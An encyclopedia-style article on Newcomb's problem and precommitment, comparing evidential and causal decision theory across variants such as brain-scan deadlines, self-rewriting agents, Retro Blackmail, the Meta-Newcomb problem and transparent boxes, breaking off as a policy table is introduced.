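# When a precommitment counts in Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and related cases

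## Newcomb's problem and what it means to precommit

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In it, a predictor forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. Philosophers have since devised many related cases, with blackmailers, drivers in the desert and transparent boxes. A precommitment is any step an agent takes before a choice that settles how it will choose. In these cases, an agent who could precommit before the prediction would usually profit from doing so. Few writers doubt that precommitting early is wise. The disagreement is about when it becomes too late, and about what an agent who never precommitted should do.

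### Two boxes and two theories

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives this version of Newcomb's problem. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only B ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in the past put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B. She has already made her prediction and left.

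When Nozick retold the case in Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, he gave no percentage for the predictor's accuracy and said only that the chooser has "enormous confidence" in the predictor. He also closed a loophole by specifying that box B stays empty if the predictor expects the chooser to leave the choice to a random event, such as a coin toss.

| | B holds $1,000,000 | B is empty |
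|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two theories of rational choice lead to different conclusions about this table. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that has the best expected outcome given that the agent performs it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act it expects to have the best causal effects. In both theories, an expected outcome is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

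The disagreement is about the weights, as Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, makes plain in a pair of formulas. Let A be an act, let S range over the states of the world that the act cannot influence (here, B full and B empty), and let V be the value of an outcome. Then

- EDT ranks acts by the sum of Pr(S given A) × V(S and A);
- CDT ranks acts by the sum of Pr(S) × V(S and A).

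An EDT agent therefore asks how likely a full box is *given* each act. If it takes one box, the predictor has probably foreseen this, and B is full with probability 0.99. If it takes two, B is full with probability 0.01. With money standing in for value, the sums are:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000;
- two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

(Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for one-boxing in their passage on EDT. This is a slip, and the correct $990,000 appears a little later.)

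A CDT agent assigns the same probability, p, to box B being full whether it takes one box or two, because nothing it does now can change what is in B. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the agent can choose without estimating p. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing because it gives a better outcome whether B is full or empty.

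The problem does not require a predictor who is 99% accurate. Many of Gardner's readers calculated that one-boxing has the higher expected value once the predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005, and Gallow's version uses a predictor who is right 60% of the time.

Someone who accepts the dominance argument expects to find B empty and leave with $1,000, and still thinks that taking both boxes is best. Nozick made this point to correct readers who thought two-boxers hoped to outwit the predictor. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains the two-boxer's reasoning with the example of a friend who has seen inside B and will signal which choice would be better for you. She will signal "both" whether B is empty or full. You know her advice before she gives it, so you may as well follow it even if she does not exist.

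Nozick used a case about inheritance to argue that the correlation should not decide the matter. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills its bearers in their mid-thirties, and whoever inherits the gene also inherits a leaning towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he chooses baseball because choosing the academic life would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice is evidence about who his father is, but it cannot affect who his father is. Causal theorists likewise say that one-boxing is evidence that B is full but does nothing to fill it.

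Nozick did not rely entirely on the parallel, since the difference that makes one case clear and the other hard might also be a reason to decide them differently. One-boxers think they can identify that difference. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose functional decision theory rivals both EDT and CDT, discuss a similar case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. They answer that a predictor works out what someone will decide, which a lesion does not do.

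One-boxers also point out that both camps expect them to leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand. Causal theorists therefore have to explain why the choice they consider rational goes with the smaller sum. They usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. This is consistent, but unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already think one-boxing irrational. Philosophers still disagree about the paradox, as did the readers who wrote to *Scientific American* to try to resolve it. Of the first 148 such letters, 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured two, and 22 proposed some form of cheating or called the set-up impossible.

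### The order of events

All that the two calculations require of time is that the prediction comes before the choice. Questions about precommitment need a finer sequence:

1. The facts about the agent that the predictor relies on take their final form. These facts are the *basis of the prediction*. They might be the state of the agent's brain during a scan, its source code or its DNA.
2. The predictor makes the prediction, and fills B or leaves it empty.
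3. The agent learns the rules of the game.
4. In some versions, the agent sees the result of the prediction, for instance because both boxes are transparent.
5. The agent acts.

The prediction can be based on facts much older than the choice. In Schwarz's textbook, a demon scanned your brain last night. In Gallow's version, an evil genius did so several years ago. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) considers a predictor who finishes its work before the agent is born. The philosopher James Joyce, as Gallow reports, makes this gap in time part of the definition of the problem. For each act there is a type of brain state, and the agent is certain that it will perform the act at the later time if and only if it was in the matching state at the earlier time. On this definition, the predictor succeeds by reading the earlier brain state, which already goes together with the act.

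Learning the rules has no fixed place in the list, because the standard story gives no time for it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the agent "knows all these features of his decision problem" when he chooses, but he could have known them for a year or for a minute. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce the agent when she is already in front of the boxes and the predictor has left. Nozick's 1974 version mentions the agent's knowledge before the prediction, so a reader could easily picture an agent who knew the rules before the prediction was made, but the wording does not require this.

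Some later authors rule out advance knowledge of the prediction. Schwarz's textbook adds in brackets that you knew nothing about the scan at the time, and Gallow's evil genius works without the agent's knowledge. Schwarz's blog post *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* calls the version without advance knowledge the standard one. It may well be the version most philosophers have in mind, though several of the best-known statements of the problem leave the point open.

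The omission matters because people's answers can depend on it. Some of Gardner's correspondents wrote that their choice would depend on whether the predictor made the prediction after they had at least begun to consider the problem. If so, they would do their best to decide on one box, so that the predictor could detect the decision. If the prediction came before they had thought about the problem at all, they would take both boxes, since their deliberation could not have affected it. Some added that, in the first case, they hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take the extra thousand. Nozick commented that they underestimated the predictor. A good predictor will also foresee a last-minute change of mind.

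### What an agent can commit to

An agent that commits itself in advance may not yet know what it will see when the time comes. It therefore needs a *policy*, a rule that says what the agent does for each thing it might observe. In the original problem B is opaque and the agent observes nothing relevant, so there are only two policies, and they coincide with the two acts. Make both boxes transparent and the number rises to four:

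- take only B, whatever it holds;
- take both boxes, whatever B holds;
- take only B if it is full, and both if it is empty;
- take both if B is full, and only B if it is empty.

An agent that finds B full and takes only B could be following either of two policies, and we can't tell which from its act alone. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that they prefer to make their theory precise by having the agent choose among policies instead of single acts. Meacham uses a broader notion, the *comprehensive strategy*, which assigns an available act to every possible decision problem. He treats a decision problem as a combination of the agent's degrees of belief, its values and its available acts.

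The best-known model of how an agent commits to a policy is Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The social theorist Jon Elster generalised from this example. In his definition, as Verbeek (2007) reports it, an agent commits itself when it acts now in a way that leaves it fewer alternatives later than it would otherwise have had.

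People usually want a commitment device because, like Ulysses, they expect their preferences to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes people who plan to save for retirement but prefer one more small indulgence each time a chance to save comes close. Their commitments protect a long-term aim from a passing preference. In Newcomb's problem, the agent wants as much money as possible throughout. It has a reason to commit because someone else will act on a prediction of what it will do.

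Unlike Ulysses, an agent facing Newcomb's problem needs someone else to recognize the precommitment. According to LessWrong's *Pre-Commitment*, a page on an online forum that often discusses decision theory, a precommitment can win the million only if the predictor can detect it, and it binds the agent to the act only if the agent follows through. A secret vow that leaves no trace in the information the predictor uses therefore can't win the million, and a public announcement that the agent later ignores isn't binding. A capable predictor will have discounted such an announcement anyway.

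The same page describes a weaker device from game theory, a penalty larger than whatever the agent would gain by breaking its commitment. Suppose that before the prediction the agent signs a contract to forfeit $5,000 if it takes both boxes. The agent can still take both, but doing so now leaves it $4,000 worse off than taking only B, whatever B contains, so even a CDT agent will take one box. The contract works by changing the payoffs. *Binding* is a stronger precommitment that removes the later choice altogether, so the agent will carry out the plan whatever it then thinks.

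### Binding as an extra option or as extra willpower

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) started much of the discussion of binding, though it is about puzzles involving infinity rather than predictors. In one of its cases, which Meacham uses as his main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes within two minutes. Half the apple is worth half a unit of value to her, a quarter is worth a quarter of a unit, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is thrown out of Eden and loses ten units.

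Accepting any one piece leaves Eve slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, because a single piece never makes the difference between taking finitely many and infinitely many. So she accepts each piece as it comes and eats the whole apple. She gains one unit from the apple but loses ten by losing Eden, which leaves her nine units worse off than if she had refused every piece. If she could bind herself at the start to accept only the first hundred pieces, say, she would get nearly all of the apple and keep Eden.

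Meacham finds two natural ways to understand the ability to precommit. It could be a matter of having additional options. If the agent's possible sequences of choices form a branching tree, the agent has a further set of acts at every branching point, one for each comprehensive strategy. Each act takes the agent straight to the end point that following the strategy from there would have reached. (Meacham also allows for partial versions, which cut off some later branches and leave the others open.) Alternatively, the ability could be a trait of character. The tree is unchanged, but the agent has the resolve to make a plan and invariably carry it through.

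Only the extra option lets an agent who follows standard theory, whether CDT or EDT, do better than it otherwise would. Suppose that a CDT agent hears about Newcomb's problem a week before the predictor examines the agent, and that it has a binding act available, perhaps a pill that will make it take one box. Taking the pill now would causally affect what the predictor finds. If the predictor is as accurate about agents who have taken the pill as about others, the agent can expect $990,000 if it takes the pill, compared with $11,000 if it remains a two-boxer. Both CDT and EDT therefore recommend taking it.

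Without the pill, an agent with an iron will can plan to take both boxes or only one. If it plans to take both, it does so and ends up where a weak-willed CDT agent would have. If it plans to take one, CDT still rules out one-boxing when the agent reaches the boxes, so if it sticks to the plan, it is no longer following CDT. An agent that follows CDT at every choice therefore cannot, by definition, get rich by sticking to a one-boxing plan, however strong its will.

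The line between the two readings is less sharp than it looks. Meacham concedes in a footnote that one might model an iron-willed person's decision as an act that leads directly to the planned outcome, which would make willpower one more option in the tree, but he doesn't pursue the point. The difference is whether the agent still has a choice when the time comes. An agent that has bound itself has none. In what decision theorists call *resolute choice*, the agent could depart from its earlier plan, and a fresh calculation would favour doing so, but it decides to keep to the plan.

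Schwarz distinguishes binding yourself to one-box from deciding to one-box. He thinks it uncontroversial that an agent who knows of the game before the prediction and can bind itself to one-boxing should do so. He describes binding as turning your future self into an automaton that executes the plan. The agent may have been rational to bind itself, but it never decides to one-box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on CDT describes a person who instead cultivates a disposition to one-box and later does so freely. A causal theorist can approve of cultivating the disposition and still hold that the resulting act is irrational. On both accounts, a good reason to prepare to one-box is not by itself a good reason to one-box.

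If binding is an extra option, an agent that can bind itself faces a different decision problem from one that cannot. Arntzenius and colleagues think that an agent without this power is merely unlucky, and that its losses do not count against the theory it follows. Meacham replies that what the agent could have achieved in another situation does not excuse bad results in the one it is in. Many agents in Newcomb's problem cannot bind themselves in time, either because they have no means of doing so or because they first hear of the game after the predictor has left. Two-boxers typically tell such an agent that the million was once within its reach but no longer is. One-boxers tend to answer that it can still take one box and find the money there. To judge between them, we need to know how late a commitment can still help, and whether an agent that made none has reason to act as if it had.

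## How the prediction sets a deadline for committing

A causal decision theorist can consistently advise the same agent to commit to one-boxing on Monday and to take both boxes on Friday, if the predictor gathers its information in between. Burgess bases his solution in *The Newcomb problem* (2004) on this point. He divides the problem into two stages. The first lasts until the predictor has gained the information it will use, and the second covers everything after that. During the first stage you can still influence whether the million goes into box B, and you make this most likely by committing to one-boxing. In the second stage you no longer have that influence, so Burgess recommends taking both boxes.

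He argues for two-boxing on the ground that the $990,000 EDT assigns to one-boxing relies on evidence the agent would have only if it took one box. An agent that is still deliberating doesn't have that evidence, and on the evidence it does have, two-boxing is better at every moment of the deliberation. Evidential theorists are unlikely to accept this, since their theory evaluates an act by counting the evidence it would bring. The deadline in this problem also matters less to them than to causal theorists, because as long as B stays opaque, an EDT agent takes one box whether or not it committed beforehand.

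In the forum post *Newcomb's paradox complete solution*, Omega (the usual name for the predictor in online discussions) scans your brain at noon, and you choose at six. The post treats the state of your brain at noon and the number of boxes you take at six as two decisions. Someone who could make them independently would do best to have a one-boxer's brain at noon and then take both boxes, for £1,001,000. According to the post, people probably can't do this, because what they do at six comes from the state of their brains.

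Burgess's advice has an awkward consequence. An agent that accepts all of it knows at eleven in the morning that by six it will consider two-boxing rational, and a good predictor will know this too. Burgess later compared Newcomb's problem with the toxin puzzle, in which someone can earn a large reward by intending now to drink a non-lethal toxin later, after the reward has arrived. By the time they are due to drink, they already have the money and would gain nothing by drinking. Burgess (2012) argues in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* that both problems show you can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it.

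It is hard to form an intention that you already expect to have no reason to carry out. Burgess's two-stage advice therefore works smoothly only for an agent that can bind itself, because binding leaves no decision to make at six. An agent that relies on resolve has to ignore his evening advice to benefit from his morning advice.

### Why the basis matters and the boxes do not

Burgess ends the first stage when the predictor has its information. One could naturally put the deadline later, when the predictor fills the boxes, and the statistician Radford Neal, a recent defender of CDT, comes close to doing so. Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) describes a facility where each participant first spends a short time in an examination room. When the participant leaves, the predictor makes a prediction from the results, and perhaps from the participant's history (age, grades,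 place of birth), and fills the boxes. The participant then enters a deliberation room, with pencil, paper and plenty of time.

Neal considers the time when the boxes are filled crucial. Only thinking that takes place before then might influence the prediction, and in that case CDT and EDT need not disagree. The deadline can't be later than the filling of the boxes, but it can be earlier. In Neal's facility, it seems to fall when the participant leaves the examination room, because a thought that first occurs to them in the corridor can't affect the prediction, even if the boxes are still empty.

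The prediction could even come after the choice. Suppose the agent chooses at six, and at seven the predictor, who has not heard what the agent did, looks at the noon scan and decides whether to pay the million. Nothing the agent did at six affects the payment, so a CDT agent takes the extra thousand just as before. Wolpert and Benford (2013) reach a similar result with a different argument in *The lesson of Newcomb's paradox*. They trace the paradox to two conflicting readings of how its probabilities fit together, and find that the paradox stays the same if the algorithm makes its "prediction" after the choice.

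The deadline comes late if the prediction is based on evidence from just before the choice. Neal mentions the philosopher Peter Slezak's suggestion that a predictor could use EEG recordings, which may reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person becomes aware of it. Neal calls such a short gap ridiculous. With such a predictor, nearly all of the agent's deliberation would come before the deadline, so a CDT agent would have a causal reason to steer its deliberation towards taking one box.

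Some philosophers deny that anything new happens in the deliberation room. Neal cites Spohn's view that even someone who had never considered the question had already decided before the prediction, because thinking about it only reveals a view they already held. Viger and colleagues likewise treat the choice as the end of a process that began before the prediction. Neal rightly objects that people do reconsider and sometimes reach quite different conclusions, but a predictor who is right 99% of the time must foresee most of these changes of mind. The causal argument depends only on the more modest claim that a change of mind in the deliberation room does not alter what the predictor found in the examination room.

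An early commitment can also fail. Neal discusses a game-show story by Viger and colleagues in which an oracle named Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, which she is. Neal infers that Cassandra knows how such students usually choose, and so leaves the box empty. If the contestant had secretly committed to one-boxing a month before the interview, she would have given the same answer and the box would still have been empty. She could have influenced Cassandra only by staying out of graduate school, so her deadline was in effect the day she enrolled.

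### Moving the basis back

Once we know what a predictor relies on, we can put a date on an agent's last chance to commit.

| Basis of the prediction | Last chance for a commitment to influence it |
|---|---|
| A brain scan at noon today | This morning |
| A copy of the agent's source code from last year | Just before the copying |
| The agent's DNA at birth | None during the agent's life |
| Facts from before the agent's birth | None during the agent's life |

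An agent that learned of the game in time could have influenced the scan, and perhaps the copying. If it missed the chance, a two-boxer can call this bad luck, because committing would have helped at one time but the agent lacked the knowledge or the means. An agent whose DNA is the basis for the prediction never had such a time. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in a note in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that if the predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth, CDT recommends two-boxing from every standpoint after the birth.

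As they explain in their note, the policy a CDT agent "would have committed to in advance" depends on how far in advance and on how the predictor works, so it is not always one-boxing. Cooper and colleagues avoid this difficulty by judging policies evidentially, which makes one-boxing the best policy in Newcomb's problem however old the predictor's information is.

EDT and CDT disagree even when the predictor is much less accurate than 99%, a level that sounds far-fetched for one who reads DNA. At 51%, EDT values one-boxing at $510,000 and two-boxing at $491,000, while CDT still favours two-boxing by $1,000. A weak statistical link between genes and choices would therefore be enough for the two theories to disagree, provided that the choice remains just as informative about the prediction after the agent has taken account of everything else it knows about itself. Neal makes this a condition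 of any genuine Newcomb problem. A woman who already knew that she had the typical genes of a two-boxer would learn nothing more about box B by taking one box.

Meacham considers a more extreme case, in which the predictor finishes before the agent is born, and asks what a CDT agent would do if it could bind itself. Suppose that at the age of twenty it can take a free pill that will make it one-box for the rest of its life. The pill can't change what is in box B, so by the agent's causal reasoning, its only possible effect is to make the agent leave $1,000 behind. The agent therefore turns the pill down, later takes both boxes, and very probably finds B empty.

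Arntzenius and colleagues hold that losses suffered only by agents who cannot bind themselves do not count against a theory, a view Meacham calls the Binding Principle. Someone who accepts this principle might excuse a CDT agent for getting only $1,000 after the noon scan because it had no way to bind itself that morning. That excuse fails if the predictor did its work before the agent was born, because the agent would then get only $1,000 even if it could bind itself in any way.

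Meacham rejects the principle, so he does not offer the case as a refutation of CDT. But the case does show that CDT's defenders cannot blame all of its losses on the lack of a precommitment device. They must instead reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, here that of people who do not exist yet. According to *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, even causal theorists agree about precommitting early, but that agreement covers only agents who can still affect what the predictor examines.

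### An agent that rewrites itself

Few people will meet a predictor who studied them before birth. A computer program could more easily meet a similar predictor, since anyone who obtains its code can keep a copy and study it later. A program that can edit its own code is also unusually able to bind itself. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask what a CDT agent with this ability would turn itself into.

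Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents. Each can cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. CDT recommends defecting, because the other agent's choice is causally independent of one's own and defecting adds 1 either way. Soares and Fallenstein then add two opportunities for the agent to rewrite itself:

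1. The agent may rewrite its decision procedure.
2. Someone copies the agent.
3. Each of the two resulting agents may rewrite its own procedure.
4. They play the prisoner's dilemma.

Before the copying, a rewrite makes both players cooperators and raises the payoff from 1 to 2, so CDT recommends it. After the copying, each agent believes it cannot influence the other. If neither has changed by then, CDT recommends that they stay as they are, and both end up with 1. The agents' preferences are the same at both times.

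Soares and Fallenstein generalise from this to any CDT agent that rewrites itself at a time *t*. The agent will adopt a procedure that, from then on, chooses whatever would have counted as best by the causal picture of the world at *t*. It will do well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after *t* and badly in those that began before. Such a successor is called "Son of CDT". According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the successor takes one box if Omega examines it and then sets up Newcomb's problem, but takes both if Omega examined the original CDT agent and worked out from it what the successor would be like.

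A CDT agent could instead build a simpler successor that takes one box in every case. If the predictor's information dates from after the rewrite, both designs take one box and can expect the million. If the information is older, the simpler design takes only B and the more complicated one takes both boxes, which the CDT agent values at $1,000 more whatever B holds. The agent therefore has a reason to include the exception for old information, as long as it thinks it might meet a predictor with such information and the exception takes almost no effort to write.

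The exception can be expensive, as in Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy artificial agent's *original* source code and uses it to predict the agent's behaviour. The researcher can deploy a virus that will cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million to deactivate it. The researcher is risk-averse and will deploy the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. After the researcher gets the code, but before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus, the agent can rewrite itself so that it will never pay.

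A CDT agent declines the rewrite, even though the researcher would leave it alone if its original code showed that it would rewrite itself and refuse to pay. It reasons much like a two-boxer. The researcher's forecast depends on what the old copy of the code would do, which the agent can't influence. If the copy would rewrite itself, the threat will never come, whatever the agent does now. If it would not, the threat will come anyway, and an agent that cannot pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. So the agent leaves itself unchanged. The researcher foresees this, deploys the virus and collects the money.

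Soares and Fallenstein estimate that an agent certain that the copy would decline the rewrite might even pay $49 million to avoid being forced to accept it. Offering the rewrite earlier, even before the researcher obtains the original code, would not help. That code is as old as the agent, so for a CDT agent the problem resembles the one with DNA. If the researcher were instead about to steal the agent's current code and base the prediction on it, the agent would pay for the chance to commit to refusing.

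### Is the cut-off arbitrary?

Arbital calls the moment when the successor's code leaves the CDT agent one of "magical significance" for the successor. Any further agents that the successor creates inherit the same date, and long afterwards they will still care whether a predictor's knowledge of them comes from before or after it. If two predictors used the same method, were equally accurate and offered the same prizes, such an agent would take one box from one predictor and both boxes from the other only because one predictor's information dated from before that moment and the other's from after it.

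A causal theorist can reply that the date marks a real limit on what the agent could still influence when it rewrote itself. People accept such limits elsewhere. A burglar alarm installed on 7 May protects the house from that day on, and nobody finds the date mysterious because the alarm did nothing about a burglary on the 6th. If the CDT agent had rewritten itself a year earlier, the cut-off would have been a year earlier for the same reason.

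This seems to answer the charge that the date is arbitrary, because a rule fixes it, but it does not fully justify what the successor does. When the successor faces the boxes, it can no longer influence any prediction about it, because every one has already been made. Under strict CDT, it should therefore take both boxes every time. Yet it takes one box from some predictors because its maker could once have influenced their predictions. A causal theorist can therefore approve of building the successor while regarding some of its choices as irrational, as with a cultivated disposition to one-box.

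Soares and Fallenstein object more broadly that the agent's goals stay the same while its theory's advice on how to achieve them changes over time. They conclude that CDT aims at the wrong target, and add that EDT is unstable for similar reasons. A causal theorist will answer that the agent's opportunities have changed but the standard for judging them has not. The underlying disagreement is about whether an agent's decision now also settles what an exact copy of it decides. Those who think it does will see no point in the cut-off, which will seem obvious to everyone else.

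### Doubt about who moves first

In all of these cases the agent knows whether the deadline has passed. Someone who really faced the two boxes might suspect a trick, for instance that the predictor can still slip the million in or out after seeing the choice. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, builds this suspicion into a game with three moves:

1. The predictor puts an amount *x*, either $1,000,000 or nothing, into box B.
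2. The agent chooses without knowing *x*.
3. With probability *p*, the predictor observes the choice and resets B to match it, with the million for one-boxing and nothing for two-boxing. Otherwise *x* stays where it is.

The agent's expected payoffs are then

- one box: (1 − *p*) × *x* + *p* × $1,000,000;
- two boxes: (1 − *p*) × *x* + $1,000.

The term with *x* is the same in both lines, so the agent can ignore what the predictor did at the start. One-boxing is better when *p* × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, that is, when *p* exceeds 0.001. An agent who thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor can still change the box gains $10,000 in expectation by taking B alone and gives up $1,000.

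A CDT agent can accept every step of this, because with probability *p* its choice causes what ends up in the box. If it suspects that it may be a simulation inside the predictor, it has a similar reason to take one box. The result also helps explain the accuracy of 0.5005 at which EDT switches to one-boxing. A predictor that sees the choice one time in a thousand, and otherwise fills B by tossing a fair coin, is right with probability 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005. An EDT agent treats this accuracy the same whether it comes from occasional peeking or from slightly reliable psychology, while a CDT agent gives weight only to the peeking.

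Weber also works out what the predictor should do, assuming that it aims only to be right and knows the agent's *p*. The predictor can then deduce the choice without any insight into the agent's character. It fills B at the start if *p* is above the threshold and leaves it empty if *p* is below. With this strategy it is always right, and an agent who firmly believes that the boxes are out of the predictor's reach ends up with $1,000. Weber suggests reading *p* as a measure of how far the *predictor* has committed itself. At *p* = 0 the predictor is fully committed and the agent's choice cannot affect what is in B, so the agent gains when the predictor is unable to commit.

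The single threshold depends on valuing every extra dollar equally. Weber extends the model to other attitudes to risk, and there the amount *x* matters again. Take a cautious agent for whom the value of money grows with its square root. If it thinks that B started out empty, it should take one box only when *p* is above about 3.2%. If it thinks that B started out full, 0.05% is enough. Between these figures each expectation confirms itself: an agent that expects an empty box takes both, an agent that expects a full one takes B alone, and the predictor can be right about either. (Weber counts only the outcome with the full box as an equilibrium in this range, but the other appears to meet his conditions too.)

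The pattern reverses for a risk-seeking agent. If the agent's value grows with the square of the money, then for *p* between 0.0001% and about 0.2% it prefers to take one box when it expects B to be empty and both when it expects B to be full. Whatever the predictor puts in B first, the agent prefers the choice that would make the prediction wrong, so the predictor can't be certain of predicting correctly.

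Despite the title of Weber's paper, none of this probably resolves Newcomb's paradox, because the usual version of the problem sets *p* at zero. Neal's conditions make that explicit, since nobody can change the contents of the boxes later and the participants have such good evidence about the set-up that they ignore the possibility of being wrong about it. When *p* is zero, Weber's formula gives the same answer as CDT.

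Weber's account of the predictor's track record also has a gap. If agents' values of *p* were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a predictor that always put in the million would be right about 99.9% of them, which Weber calls consistent with the standard narrative. But it would be wrong about nearly everyone who took both boxes, and Neal requires a predictor to be equally good with one-boxers and two-boxers. The model is more useful as a warning that people who one-box when someone describes the game to them may not be rejecting causal reasoning, if they are even slightly unsure that the boxes are closed for good.

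### The Meta-Newcomb problem

In Weber's game the agent starts with a fixed value of *p*. *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom 2001) makes *p* depend on the agent's choice. The boxes and prizes are the usual ones. The predictor has either already set the contents of B, based on a prediction, or will wait to see the choice and then put the million in B if and only if the agent takes B alone. In cases like this the predictor moves first about half the time. If that were all the agent knew, a CDT agent would take one box, since a half is far above 0.1%.

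But there is also a metapredictor, who has an excellent record of predicting both the predictor and the agent. The metapredictor tells the agent that either the agent will take both boxes and the predictor will move afterwards, or the agent will take only B and the predictor has already moved.

Someone who does not reason causally can take B alone and get $1,000,000. A CDT agent cannot settle on a choice. If it expects to take both boxes, the predictor has probably not moved yet, so the agent's choice will determine what goes into B. Taking B alone would then get it $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, so it switches. But now that it expects to take B alone, the predictor has probably already moved. B is probably full, nothing the agent does will change that, and taking both boxes would get it another $1,000. So it switches back, and the same reasoning starts again.

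Meacham calls this kind of case *decision instability*: whichever act the agent supposes it will perform, some other act then looks better. If the metapredictor is never wrong, the probability that the predictor has yet to move equals the probability that the agent will take both boxes. By Weber's threshold, CDT favours one box when that probability is above 0.1% and both boxes when it is below. The agent's reasoning is therefore stable only if it is exactly 99.9% confident that it will take one box. At that point the two acts have equal expected value, so the calculation determines how confident the agent should be but gives it no reason to choose either act.

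Burgess's advice doesn't help here, because the agent cannot find out which stage it is in without first knowing what it will do. The two-boxers' choice still determines what goes into B and leaves it empty, while the one-boxers choose when the million is already in B and their choice can't affect it.

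## What changes when the agent sees the result before choosing

A CDT agent must commit before the predictor has its information. An EDT agent has no such deadline. Even if it first hears of the game after the boxes' contents are fixed, it still takes only B and expects $990,000. It prefers taking only B until it learns what B contains.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows both limits by adding an earlier move to Newcomb's problem. In one version, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract under which it owes $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A CDT agent signs if the predictor has not yet made the prediction, and otherwise refuses. With a 99% accurate predictor, signing before the prediction raises its expected payoff from $11,000 to $690,000 after the fee. An EDT agent never signs, because it will take one box anyway. In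 the other version, the agent can look into box B before choosing. A CDT agent doesn't care whether it looks, since it will take both boxes regardless, but an EDT agent refuses to look.

EDT refuses to one-box here because it weights each outcome by its probability given the act. Before the agent looks, its choice is strong evidence about what B holds. Once it has seen a million dollars in B, the probability that B is full is 1 whichever act it chooses, and once it has seen an empty box, that probability is 0. The choice is no longer evidence about B, so the two acts differ only by the extra $1,000. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents the link between choice and money as a path in a diagram, running from the agent's choice back to the rule the agent follows, then to the prediction, and on to the money. An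 EDT agent that hasn't looked one-boxes because of that path, and seeing the result of the prediction blocks it.

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius separates the learning from everything else that might change. In an example from Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, one box holds $1, and Mary must take either both boxes or only the second. The second box holds $10 if a 90% reliable predictor expected her to take it alone, and otherwise nothing. She types her choice into a computer, and an hour later the game-master carries it out. In between, she sees what the boxes hold. Here is how EDT values her options, on the assumption that she no longer fully trusts her memory of what she typed:

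| | Second box alone | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Before she sees the contents | $9 | $2 |
| After she sees nothing in the second box | $0 | $1 |
| After she sees $10 in the second box | $10 | $11 |

Mary therefore knows, as she types, that within the hour she will wish she had typed "both", whatever she sees. Arntzenius thinks a rational person should not be able to foresee this. In his view, how much you want an option now should equal how much you expect, on average, to want it later, at least if only your evidence changes in between. He asks you to imagine a friend who shares your aims and starting beliefs but has learned more. You would follow the friend's advice, and your better-informed future self is in the same position.

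CDT passes this test because it uses the unconditional probability that the box is full, and your current probability should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have later. This does not hold for probabilities conditional on an act. An evidential theorist can reply that the friend would recommend both boxes whatever he saw, and that people who take such advice usually find only the dollar.

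### Two transparent boxes

Mary chooses before she sees the contents, but in the transparent Newcomb problem both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees what they contain before choosing. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper proposed a case of this kind, and Yudkowsky and Soares use a version from Gary Drescher. In Drescher's version, the predictor put $1,000,000 in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave A behind on seeing both boxes full.

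An agent that sees that box B is full gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking only B. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both. The predictor can anticipate this, so followers of either theory rarely find B full.

The cost depends on the agent's policy. Suppose again that the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent that always takes both boxes gets $1,000 when the predictor is right and $1,001,000 when she is wrong, so it can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Now suppose that the agent commits beforehand to leaving A behind if B is full, and stays free to take both if B is empty. It gets $1,000,000 when the predictor is right and $1,000 when she is wrong, which comes to $990,000 + $10 = $990,010. The same arithmetic gives a value to each of the four policies:

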